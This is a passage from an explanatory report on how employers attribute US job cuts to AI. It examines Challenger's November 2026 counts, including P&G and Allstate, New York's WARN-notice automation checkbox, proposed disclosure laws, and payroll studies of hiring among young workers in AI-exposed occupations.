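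AI's place among the reasons is unclear. Human Resources Director reported that P&G had named AI, but didn't quote the company. The Dow Jones report doesn't mention AI. In it, Reynaert talked about automation and the need for "a workforce with the skills to scale and optimize these technologies". P&G has been digitising and automating its supply chain for several years under a programme called Supply 3.0. *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026) also links the planned savings to automation.

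### Factory automation and AI

A lot of factory automation is nothing like the chatbots and coding tools that many readers will think of when they see "AI" next to a number of job cuts. On a laundry detergent line, for example, one machine fills, caps and labels the bottles, following a fixed program that engineers could have written thirty years ago. A camera then photographs each bottle, and software trained on pictures of good and bad labels rejects the crooked ones. This software is AI, but it can only inspect labels. A robot arm stacks the cases on a pallet by repeating the same movements. In the office, a planner uses a forecasting model to decide how many bottles to make next week, and perhaps a chatbot to draft the maintenance schedule.

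Suppose the line needs ten people per shift before the company installs the camera and the robot arm. The camera replaces one inspector, and the arm replaces two people who stacked cases by hand. The company could truthfully say it cut three jobs because of "automation and AI", although AI replaced only one person.

Challenger probably counted P&G's cuts under AI, although the plan seems to fit its small "Technological Update (automation)" category. Without P&G, there are hardly enough other cuts to explain the AI total. At least 14,043 of November's AI-attributed cuts came from outside technology. Blumenfeld reports 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies and 5,711 at insurers. If P&G accounted for 10,400 of these and Challenger counted them under another reason, the two industries had at most 12,118 cuts left for AI. Other industries outside technology would then have to account for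 at least 1,925 more, but Andy Challenger mentioned only consumer goods makers and insurers as the new companies citing AI.

### Turning a range into one number

Challenger records the figure a company announces, but that rule doesn't determine how it counts "20% to 30%", which must be converted to a single number before it can be added to a monthly total.

State totals may indicate how many P&G cuts Challenger counted, because it may list cuts under the employer's home state, and P&G is based in Cincinnati, Ohio. Ohio led all states in November with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger counted 30% of P&G's 52,000 product-supply employees, or 15,600, all other Ohio employers announced only 190 cuts. That would be very few, since Ohio averaged about 1,200 cuts a month from January through July, so the close match may be a coincidence. If Challenger used the midpoint of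 25%, the others announced 2,790 cuts, and if it used 20%, they announced 5,390. A figure between 25% and 30% therefore seems most likely.

Whichever number Challenger chose, it probably included jobs in many of the 35 countries. Ohio's total doesn't mean that Ohio will lose 15,790 jobs.

AI's published share of November's cuts was 27.9%. The last two columns of the table show what the share would have been if Challenger had counted P&G's plan differently. In one, Challenger files the plan under automation. In the other, it keeps the positions under AI but spreads them evenly over the 50 months from November 2026 through December 2030.

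| P&G's cut | Positions | Part of November's AI total | Positions per month over 50 months | AI share if filed under automation | AI share if spread over 50 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10,400 | 50% | 208 | 14.1% | 16.6% |
| 25% | 13,000 | 62% | 260 | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| 30% | 15,600 | 74% | 312 | 7.2% | 9.5% |

At 30%, P&G alone would have raised AI's share of the month's cuts from about 9%, the same as in September, to 28%.

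Spreading only P&G's plan isn't quite fair, because if Challenger spread every long plan, November would also include some of the cuts from older ones, such as PayPal's from May. Over a decade or so the total would be about the same, but the monthly figures would be much less erratic. However, Challenger would have to guess each plan's schedule, since employers rarely publish one.

Recording the whole plan at once also creates problems later. If P&G stops at 20%, a count based on 30% will probably stay 5,200 too high. If P&G announces in 2028 that it is closing a factory, Challenger will count those jobs twice unless it recognises that they were already in the 2026 total.

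Challenger, Gray & Christmas named P&G and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder as the main sources of the 10,057 consumer products cuts in August. The August report doesn't give P&G's number or the departments affected. Ohio had 8,743 cuts that month, about 7,500 more than its earlier average, so P&G's share may have been several thousand. If some of those jobs were in product supply, they could be in both the August and November totals.

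The stated reason probably changed as well. Employers nationwide attributed only 3,462 cuts to AI in August, so at least 6,595 of the consumer products cuts had some other reason. If P&G's August cut was close to 7,500, most of it was attributed to something other than AI, perhaps restructuring, the most cited reason that month. The company's much larger plan in November was apparently attributed to AI.

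### Few layoffs at first

P&G may be able to carry out much of the plan without dismissing anyone. If 5.4% of the product-supply workforce left each year from the end of 2026 and P&G replaced none of them, the workforce would be 20% smaller by the end of 2030. A 30% reduction would require 8.5% to leave each year. Some factories lose people faster than that, but people would have to leave the jobs that P&G no longer needs.

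Suppose P&G cuts 15,600 positions, a quarter of them in the United States, and half of those through attrition. Both fractions are invented. That would mean 1,950 US layoffs, or 39 a month for 50 months. The official estimate of layoffs and discharges would count each layoff in the month it happened, but 39 a month would be too few to notice in the national figure.

In early December, Challenger reported a 71% rise in announced cuts just as weekly jobless claims fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St. The delay between announcements and job losses helps to explain how both could happen, because a worker can't claim unemployment benefit in 2026 for a job that ends in 2029.

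### Allstate

Much less is known about Allstate's cut. *Human Resources Director* reports that AI was a factor but doesn't say how many jobs the company will cut, which roles will go, or whether it will use layoffs or attrition.

The industry and state totals allow a rough estimate of Allstate's cuts. Insurers announced an average of 873 cuts a month from January through August, so November's 5,711 was about 4,800 more than usual. Illinois, where Allstate has its headquarters, had 7,160 cuts in November, about 4,600 more than its average for the same eight months. If Allstate caused both jumps, it announced between 4,500 and 5,000 cuts. Stock Analysis' *The Allstate Corporation (ALL)* (2025) lists 55,400 employees at the end of 2024, so that would be 8% or 9% of its workforce. But other insurers, or other employers in Illinois, could account for part of either jump. Missouri's cuts rose from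 105 a year earlier to 10,362, so the month's total clearly included large plans by employers that the news coverage didn't name.

Allstate has AI systems that do work its employees used to do. Its chief executive, Tom Wilson, said in early November that an AI system called ALLIE had "been expanded to handle millions of service calls" (24/7 Wall St., *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls*, 2026). The company has also launched an AI customer service agent, Ask Allstate, and plans to offer customers a personal AI assistant in early 2027 (Hemenway, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*, 2026). This is better evidence that AI is replacing workers than P&G, Meta or Visa has offered.

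Still, "millions of calls" may amount to fewer jobs than it sounds. An adviser who takes 50 calls a day for 230 days a year handles 11,500 calls. If ALLIE handled five million calls a year from start to finish, it would do the work of about 435 advisers. To replace 4,600, it would have to handle about 53 million. So if Allstate's cut is close to 4,600 jobs, either AI must also be reducing other work, such as claims handling or programming, or the company is counting on tools it hasn't finished, or much of the cut has other causes.

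Allstate's finances are a possible cause of its job cuts. Its net income fell by nearly 45% in the third quarter because of catastrophe losses (Hemenway, 2026, *Allstate Q3 Net Income Drops About 45% on Higher Catastrophe Losses*). Insurers expect some bad quarters and wouldn't normally dismiss thousands of people over one, but a bad quarter can make managers more eager to save money.

By November, insurers as a whole had lost jobs for 13 months in a row, according to *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026). In July, *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* (Snape, 2026) described job cuts as intensifying, though it was unclear whether the technology funded by the savings was producing the results insurers expected. This is more consistent with insurers cutting jobs because of what they expected AI to do, or to pay for it, than with AI already doing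 the work.

November's 5,711 cuts were the most that Challenger had recorded for insurers in one month, but only 252 more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. If the estimate for Allstate is about right, the other insurers together announced a fairly ordinary number of cuts for one month.

### How far AI had spread beyond technology

No earlier month's totals show so many AI-attributed cuts outside technology. In May, for example, technology companies announced almost as many cuts as employers in all industries attributed to AI, so technology could have accounted for nearly all of the AI-attributed cuts. Employers outside the industry, such as Visa and PayPal, had cited AI before, but most were in financial technology and payments, where companies employ many programmers. Procter & Gamble, which makes nappies and razors, is further removed from technology than those companies.

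The change is due to very few employers, though. If Allstate announced 4,600 cuts and Challenger attributed all of them to AI, then P&G and Allstate together supplied between 71% and 96% of November's AI total, depending on which end of P&G's range Challenger used. At the upper end, all other US employers, including technology companies, would account for fewer than 800 AI-attributed cuts.

Other industries also cut more jobs than a year earlier, but for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Blumenfeld linked health care's 7,345 cuts to changes in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Non-profits announced 4,646 cuts, and Andy Challenger attributed the high total to tighter grants, donations and government funding.

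Without P&G and Allstate, AI's share of November's cuts would have been between 1% and 10% instead of 28%, but its share for the year through November would have fallen only from 20.6% to between 18% and 19%. Dozens of medium-sized employers citing AI in the same month would be stronger evidence that it was spreading through the economy. Challenger's table of reasons can't show whether that is happening, because it lists the number of positions under each reason, not the number of employers.

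## New York's question about automation on layoff notices

The Challenger count depends on what employers choose to announce. New York State also puts the question to them on an official form. Since March 2025, employers filing a WARN notice there, the advance warning of a large layoff, have faced a question about whether technology contributed to it. By February 2026, 162 employers had filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers. None of them listed AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

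### What employers have to answer

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the question in January 2025 to give the state data on how technology affects workers, according to Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. Her labor commissioner, Roberta Reardon, conceded that an AI-related layoff would be hard to define, according to Mondaq's *New York Proposal to Protect Workers Displaced by Artificial Intelligence*.

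The employer ticks a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and then names the technology, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The choices include AI and robotic processes, but the state had not defined either term by August 2025, according to Gutstein and Uddin's *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (2025).

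The law covers private employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state. They must file a notice if they close a site and 25 or more people lose their jobs. They must also file one if they lay off at least 250 people, or at least 25 who make up 33% or more of a site's workforce. The 12 nurses at Montefiore were too few to meet these thresholds, so the hospital didn't have to answer the automation question about them.

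Lawyers disagree about whether employers must answer. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, but National Law Review points out that the legislature never amended the WARN statute to include it, so employers may wonder whether it is optional.

No penalty clearly applies to a false answer. The statute's *Civil penalty* section (New York State Senate, 2014) sets a fine of up to $500 a day for failing to give notice, which the commissioner can reduce for an employer that acted in good faith. New York also has a general criminal law against knowingly filing a false document with a public office, but a prosecutor would have to show that the employer knew its answer was false, which is difficult when nobody has defined the question's terms.

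### Employers that mentioned AI elsewhere

Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the employers that filed notices without selecting technology as a reason, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). All three had discussed adopting AI tools, but that is not the same as blaming AI for a layoff, and only Amazon is a good test case.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in 2025 that the company expected generative AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" within a few years, according to the NYC Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated*. Nearly 700 of the 14,000 corporate job cuts that Amazon announced that October were in New York City, according to Rep. Foushee's office's *Congressional Report into AI's Impact on American Jobs (2025)*. Amazon's answer on the form is hard to reconcile with Beth Galetti's statement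 that AI was one reason for those cuts, but it is consistent with Jassy's later denial and may have been honest.

A total of zero across all employers is lower than the Challenger figures would suggest. From March 2025 through February 2026, employers nationwide attributed about 6% of their announced cuts to AI. The same share of the workers in New York's notices would be roughly 1,700 people. Large layoff plans make up most of the national figure, so New York could have had far fewer by chance. But the box also covers ordinary automation, such as warehouse robots and self-service checkouts, and it would be surprising if none of the more than 750 notices involved any.

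The February count ended just before the five months in which employers attributed 31% of announced US cuts to AI. In December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) again reported that no notice had cited AI, but only for the year after the change. The zero therefore applies to the form's first year and provides little evidence about the layoffs of spring and summer 2026.

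### Why nobody ticked the box

AI may rarely have been the direct cause of a layoff. In an August survey described on Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, very few businesses in New York and northern New Jersey reported layoffs caused by AI, even though many more were using it than a year earlier. Some had scaled back hiring, which doesn't require a WARN notice. Employers have less to fear from a survey than from a public filing, so the survey is fairly good evidence that the true number was small, though not zero.

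Employers may also be avoiding a legal admission. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified this as a possible obstacle before the question was added to the form. Under a union contract like Montefiore's, ticking the AI box could help the union show that the employer owed it a meeting. The employer also has to send its notice to the affected workers and local officials, so a yes could soon reach a newspaper, while leaving the box empty carries little risk.

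A press release also carries legal risks, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, but a sentence such as "AI is changing how we work" is hard to disprove. Ticking the automation box on a layoff notice makes a more specific claim, about particular jobs at a particular site. Employers therefore have a reason to mention AI loosely to investors and not at all to the state, whatever the real cause of the layoffs.

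Or the question may be too narrow. A bank that closes an office of 60 clerks to spend their salaries on data centres could truthfully tell investors that the cut was part of its AI strategy and still leave the box empty, since no technology had taken over the clerks' work. A bank that expects an AI tool to do the work next year could do the same. Many of the technology companies' cuts in 2026 were of these two kinds. National Law Review adds that employers may not know whether the question covers any contributing factor or only a sole cause.

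These explanations could all be partly true, but they predict different results if somebody looked further.

| Evidence | If AI is rarely the cause | If employers avoid the admission | If the question is too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confidential survey of the employers that filed | Few report any link to AI | Many say AI replaced staff | Many say they cut jobs to pay for AI or in anticipation of it |
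| Company records from before the layoff | No AI tool doing the work | A tool already doing the work | A tool on trial, or an AI budget that needed the money |
| Audits, with fines for false answers | The box stays empty | Some employers start ticking it | Little changes |
| New boxes for expected savings and AI spending | They stay empty | Most stay empty | Employers tick them |

The last test is the easiest but the least conclusive. An employer that was avoiding the original box might tick a new one about AI spending, because admitting to spending on AI is less awkward than admitting to replacing people.

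Some employers probably under-reported, because none ticked the box even though it also covers ordinary automation. The question's narrow wording probably matters more for the large technology companies, whose executives mostly talked about budgets and plans. Neither point shows how many New York workers AI had replaced.

### Proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a much more detailed reporting requirement on 5 November 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), listed companies and federal agencies would report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The department would decide which private companies also had to report. Each employer would give four numbers for the United States:

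- people it laid off, where this was "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating their work
- people it hired because it was adopting AI
- recently occupied positions that it had decided not to fill because AI does the work
- people it was retraining because of AI

The department would publish the results, with the underlying data, within 60 days of the quarter's end. The bill contains no penalty for failing to report or for reporting falsely.

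The imaginary company from the start, which announced 1,000 job cuts and said AI was handling routine work, shows how this would differ from the existing counts. If its explanation were true, it would report the 300 headquarters layoffs of 30 June by 30 July, and the 100 at smaller offices after the quarter in which they happened. It would also report the 200 jobs it didn't refill after people resigned or retired. Its total would be 600 positions, compared with 1,000 in the Challenger report and 300 in WARN notices. The company would leave out the foreign jobs and the cuts that never happened, and would count the 150 vacancies only if somebody had held those jobs in the previous quarter.

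The bill covers layoffs in which AI takes over the work, the narrowest part of New York's question, so a cut like Meta's, made largely to offset other investments, might not count.

Representatives Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and James Moylan, a Republican delegate from Guam, introduced a House version in June 2026, Giella reported. The Senate bill was still in the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a page on the tracker Policy Soup. Both versions will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends in January 2027.

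Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, are backing a broader bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Banks introduced it in December 2025, and Republicans Jon Husted and Roger Marshall and Democrat Maggie Hassan have joined as co-sponsors. Banks and Hickenlooper argued for it at a subcommittee hearing in July 2026, but there is no sign that it has advanced since.

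Warner has also proposed the Workforce Transparency Act of 2026, which would create a voluntary federal scheme and is before the same committee, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*.

### State laws and bills

States have moved faster. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. State senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, a Democrat, introduced it with the backing of the state's union federation. From July 2027, employers must disclose in their WARN notices when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. The law leaves the existing thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. In June, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a wider AI law that includes a similar requirement.

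Both houses of New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026. Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblyman Harry Bronson sponsored the bill, which would require annual reports from businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). They were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Giella's December survey of state laws doesn't mention the act, so Hochul probably hadn't signed it by then.

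New York's proposed automation displacement protection act is much tougher than the current law. An employer would have to describe the tasks it was automating and name the supplier of the technology, which would make it harder to claim ignorance of a vendor's software, as Montefiore's executives did. Affected workers would get 90 days of continued employment or equivalent pay, or a place in a retraining programme. National Law Review gives the maximum penalty for wilful violations as $10,000 a day, 20 times the current fine.

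| Measure | Required link between AI and the job loss | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | "Substantially due" to AI doing the work | In committee |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (federal) | AI was a factor | Subcommittee hearing in July |
| SB 951 (California) | AI or other automated technology caused it | Law, in force from July 2027 |
| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | Connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October |
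| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Annual report on AI's effects | Passed both houses, apparently unsigned |
| Automation displacement protection act (New York) | Caused "in whole or in substantial part" by automation | Introduced in early 2026 |

An employer that linked AI to its layoffs as loosely as Visa did in July could probably tell California that AI had not "caused" them, but would find it harder to tell Connecticut that AI had no connection to them. At the July hearing, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked senators for standard definitions so that researchers could "compare apples to apples". Without such definitions, a national total of the states' figures would have no clear meaning.

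### Arguments over disclosure

Supporters mostly argue that the government can't respond to a change it isn't measuring. "Good policy starts with good data," Sen. Warner said in his office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Congress lacks an alternative to Challenger's figures. The report from Foushee's office, which calls for more accountable corporate reporting, used the firm's total for January through November 2025, describing 54,694 announced cuts as "jobs lost". Reyes instead argues for disclosure on the grounds that workers deserve to know when AI could affect their jobs. A notice could tell them that even if the statewide totals were unreliable.

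Critics doubt that employers will give useful answers. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Andy Challenger went further in the July report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, warning that regulation would also make companies' announcements more guarded. If both are right, the public could learn less about layoffs with a disclosure law than without one.

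New York's experience only partly supports his warning. Employers avoided the checkbox, but they cited AI in announcements far more often in the year after it appeared. One state's checkbox, with no real penalty, was probably too weak to change what national companies told investors. The Hawley and Warner bill might have more effect, because the Labor Department would publish the underlying data. A company that attributed thousands of job cuts to AI and then reported none would have to explain the difference. It might correct the report or stop mentioning AI. If Challenger's AI total falls after California's law takes effect in July 2027, one possible reason will be that companies have become more cautious about citing AI.

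Heavier penalties would not necessarily solve this. If the state punishes only false denials, a nervous employer may tick the box for any layoff at a site where staff use a chatbot. If answering yes also requires the employer to pay for 90 days of transition, as in New York's tougher bill, the employer has a new reason to answer no. To get accurate answers, a state would need a clear definition, penalties for errors in either direction and a way to check what the software does.

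Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, suggested to the senators that the government link companies' survey answers about AI use to their hiring and wages, and that employers add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. Researchers could then check, without asking employers to explain their layoffs, whether a bank that adopts AI for customer service goes on to employ fewer advisers than one that doesn't.

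## What employment records show about AI and jobs

Employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI from January through November 2026, or about 12,900 a month. US employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million workers in October, the latest month with official figures (Carter, 2026, *Job Market*). If every AI-attributed cut had been a US layoff in the month it was announced, AI would account for about 0.8% of layoffs and discharges.

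The true share could be lower, because the announced cuts include foreign jobs, unfilled posts and plans that run until 2030. It could also be much higher. Announced cuts for all reasons averaged about 63,000 a month, equal to 4% of October's layoffs and discharges. Nobody records how many of the unannounced layoffs AI caused. If AI's share of unannounced layoffs matched its share of announced cuts, AI would account for more than 320,000 layoffs a month. That is very unlikely, because large companies make most of the announcements, while unannounced layoffs include waiters, builders at the end of a project and people fired for misconduct.

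A survey of workers suggests a share in between. In the summer of 2026 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 3% said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Among 160 million workers, that would be 4.8 million people, over 20 times the number of announced cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. If layoffs had run at October's pace since 2023, they would total about 67 million, and AI would account for 7% of them.

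The 7% is a very rough estimate. Sampling error alone could put the 3% anywhere from 2% to 4%, and people don't always know why they lost a job. But the survey is another reason to distrust SHL's finding that AI had replaced nearly one in five American workers whose employers then asked them back.

### The job market in late 2026

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate can fall even when employers cut jobs because it comes from a separate survey of households and can drop when people stop looking for work. The payroll survey, which produces the jobs figure, also has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so a fall of 6,000 is hard to distinguish from a small rise.

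We can't learn much about AI from either number, because each is a small difference between large flows. In October employers hired 5.4 million people and 5.2 million left their jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). The cuts attributed to AI in an average month equal about 0.25% of those departures.

The layoff rate was also near historic lows in October, when about 1% of workers were laid off or discharged, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). AI-attributed cuts could make up less than 0.01 percentage points of that rate, too little to change it when the department rounds to one decimal place.

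Job openings rose by 214,000 in October, to 7.739 million. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, so openings elsewhere fell slightly. AI should be able to do a lot of the work in these two industries, and Barclays and American Express announced their cuts that same month. But openings don't always lead to hires, and the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

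The low layoff rate makes a large, economy-wide wave of AI layoffs unlikely, though AI layoffs could have risen while other kinds fell. The rate does not count people whom employers never hired.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study by Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The economists used payroll records because the government's regular surveys either don't record both age and occupation or are too small to track young workers in particular jobs.

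The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. An occupation such as software development or customer service is exposed if current AI systems can do or speed up many of its tasks. GPT-4, an AI model, rated each occupation's exposure from a list of its tasks. The ratings show what AI could do, so an employer in a highly exposed industry may not use AI at all.

Across all ages, there was little sign of displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%.

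Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose 10% in the three less exposed groups. The number in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had also risen 10%. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations fell by 11%. The rest of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so the figure does not mean that AI destroyed a fifth of young people's jobs. The economists call their results descriptive and say they can't establish how much of the gap AI caused.

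They did find a pattern that fits AI better than most other explanations. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its AI model, Claude, for different tasks. Users sometimes hand over a whole task, such as writing a program, and sometimes work on it with Claude's help. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell most in occupations where people tended to hand tasks over. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth. The link was weaker for each older group.

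This doesn't prove that AI use caused the fall, since the occupations differ in many other ways. It also relies on users of one company's product, Claude, and an employer may use AI quite differently from the average Claude user.

### Fewer people hired

The gap among young workers came from hiring. After 2022, the rate at which people left their jobs, voluntarily or not, fell in both the occupations most exposed to AI and those least exposed. Among young workers, it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations. If employers had been dismissing young programmers and clerks in unusual numbers, the rate should have risen.

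Suppose an insurer employs 200 junior claims analysts. Each year 40 resign or are promoted, and the insurer hires 40 replacements. AI tools then allow 180 analysts to do the same work, so the insurer hires only 20 people that year, half the usual number. The team shrinks by 10% without anyone losing a job.

The insurer announces no job cuts for Challenger to count, doesn't have to file a WARN notice, and has no layoffs or discharges. But 20 applicants miss out on jobs they would have got a year earlier, and they don't know it. If the same proportion of the smaller team leaves the following year, the insurer needs 36 replacements, so most of the lost hiring comes back unless the tools keep improving. A gap that widens for more than three years therefore suggests a series of reductions rather than a single one, whatever the cause.

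A small drop in hiring can outweigh AI-attributed cuts. If AI led employers to hire 1% fewer people than they did in October, they would make about 54,000 fewer hires a month, four times the average monthly number of AI-attributed cuts.

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) reached a similar conclusion from movements in and out of unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in those occupations aren't leaving their jobs any faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones. If 10 people in an occupation lose their jobs each month and each searches for three months, about 30 are unemployed at any time. If each search takes four months, the number rises to about 40 without any additional layoffs.

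The New York Fed's August survey also fits this pattern. Companies reported cutting back on hiring because of AI more often than laying off workers because of it, although managers may not know how many people their companies would have hired without AI.

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, tried to estimate the number of missing white-collar jobs by extending the growth trend from 2005 to 2019. On that trend there would be about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are actually 31.9 million, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. The researchers wrote of the 1.5 million missing workers that "They're not being hired in the first place."

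The 1.5 million shortfall depends entirely on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes. If AI caused only a seventh of the shortfall, it would still account for about 214,000 jobs, which is as many as employers have announced cutting because of AI since 2023.

Their evidence on entry-level jobs is more specific but less dramatic. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but hardly changed in the whole economy. For example, an average share of 20% would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

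California's unemployment claims may show a different pattern. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses these claims to track job losses that may be related to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the tracker's results as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers exposed to AI. Layoffs could matter more in California than in the country as a whole because Meta, Block and many other technology companies that announced large cuts are based there.

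### Interest rates, overhiring and weak demand

The main objection to the Stanford study is that the gap opened almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few employers could have reorganised their hiring around it within weeks. *Looking for the Ladder*, written by two Google economists for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, calls this "implausible timeline" the central weakness of blaming AI. It suggests the cause may instead be interest rates, which the Federal Reserve raised sharply in 2022 and 2023. The job market for young people began to worsen before ChatGPT was widely available, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

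Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that higher interest rates affect employment overall but are a poor explanation for the larger fall in entry-level hiring. In their August revision, they tested this using estimates of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. Construction, for example, reacts strongly but has little exposure to AI. They found that young workers' employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and 17.8 points lower after they adjusted for interest rates.

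This test is less decisive than it looks because its estimates come from changes in interest rates before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods. They may miss how expensive borrowing affected software companies and consultancies in 2022, as the Stanford economists acknowledge. A better reply to the timing objection is that the gap kept growing after interest rates had peaked and started to fall. The objection is strong for 2023, but much weaker for the widening from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026.

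Overhiring during the pandemic could also explain part of the fall. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise and were roughly complete by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment in the exposed occupations below its pre-pandemic level, which a correction for overhiring does not easily explain.

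Technology companies did much of the overhiring, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated the analysis without them. The gap for young workers shrank only slightly. Leaving out computer occupations at all employers made almost no difference. These checks also make it unlikely that the result is explained by a 2022 tax change that stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately.

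The economists accounted for weak demand by comparing occupations within the same firm. A company short of orders should hire fewer people of every kind, so comparing its more and less exposed jobs removes the effect of the shortage. The results still pointed towards a decline for exposed young workers, but their precision varied between samples, and they changed more than the raw gap did when the economists improved their data. Earlier versions of the study had used this method for their headline figures of 13% and 16%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, conceded that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

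The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) gives a broader version of the weak-demand explanation. It describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which companies keep their staff but create few new jobs. Young people suffer most because they depend on vacancies, while people who already have jobs can stay in them. This would also explain why experienced workers in exposed occupations have been safe, so their safety isn't strong evidence for the AI explanation.

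It is harder to see why a general hiring slowdown would hurt young people more in exposed occupations. One reason is that many of these jobs require a degree, so people start them later. A 23-year-old programmer has probably just been hired, whereas a 23-year-old cook may have started at 18, before the slowdown. But starting age can't be the whole explanation, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and a noisier one among workers aged 18 to 21.

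Education is the biggest problem for the AI explanation. When the economists adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap of 18 percentage points shrank to 9. In their other sample, which starts in 2021, it shrank from 19 to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. The payroll data can't show whether the adjusted figures are better than the original ones. They are better if the pandemic damaged students' education, or if demand for graduates fell for a reason other than AI, because the adjustment then removes a distortion. But AI may be good at exactly the things that people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment wrongly removes part of AI's own effect.

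Remote work is another possible explanation, because beginners may learn less from colleagues who aren't in the office, and managers may then prefer experienced staff. In a study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link with AI in online professional profiles and job postings was much weaker after accounting for remote work. In the ADP data, the gap was still about 15 points after accounting for the same measure of remote work. The result apparently depends on the dataset, and it isn't clear which dataset is better for this purpose.

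### What national data show

ADP's sample is large but not representative of the country. It has too many large firms, manufacturers and jobs exposed to AI, and too few shops and restaurants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The table shows how much young workers' employment growth differed between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024, in percentage points.

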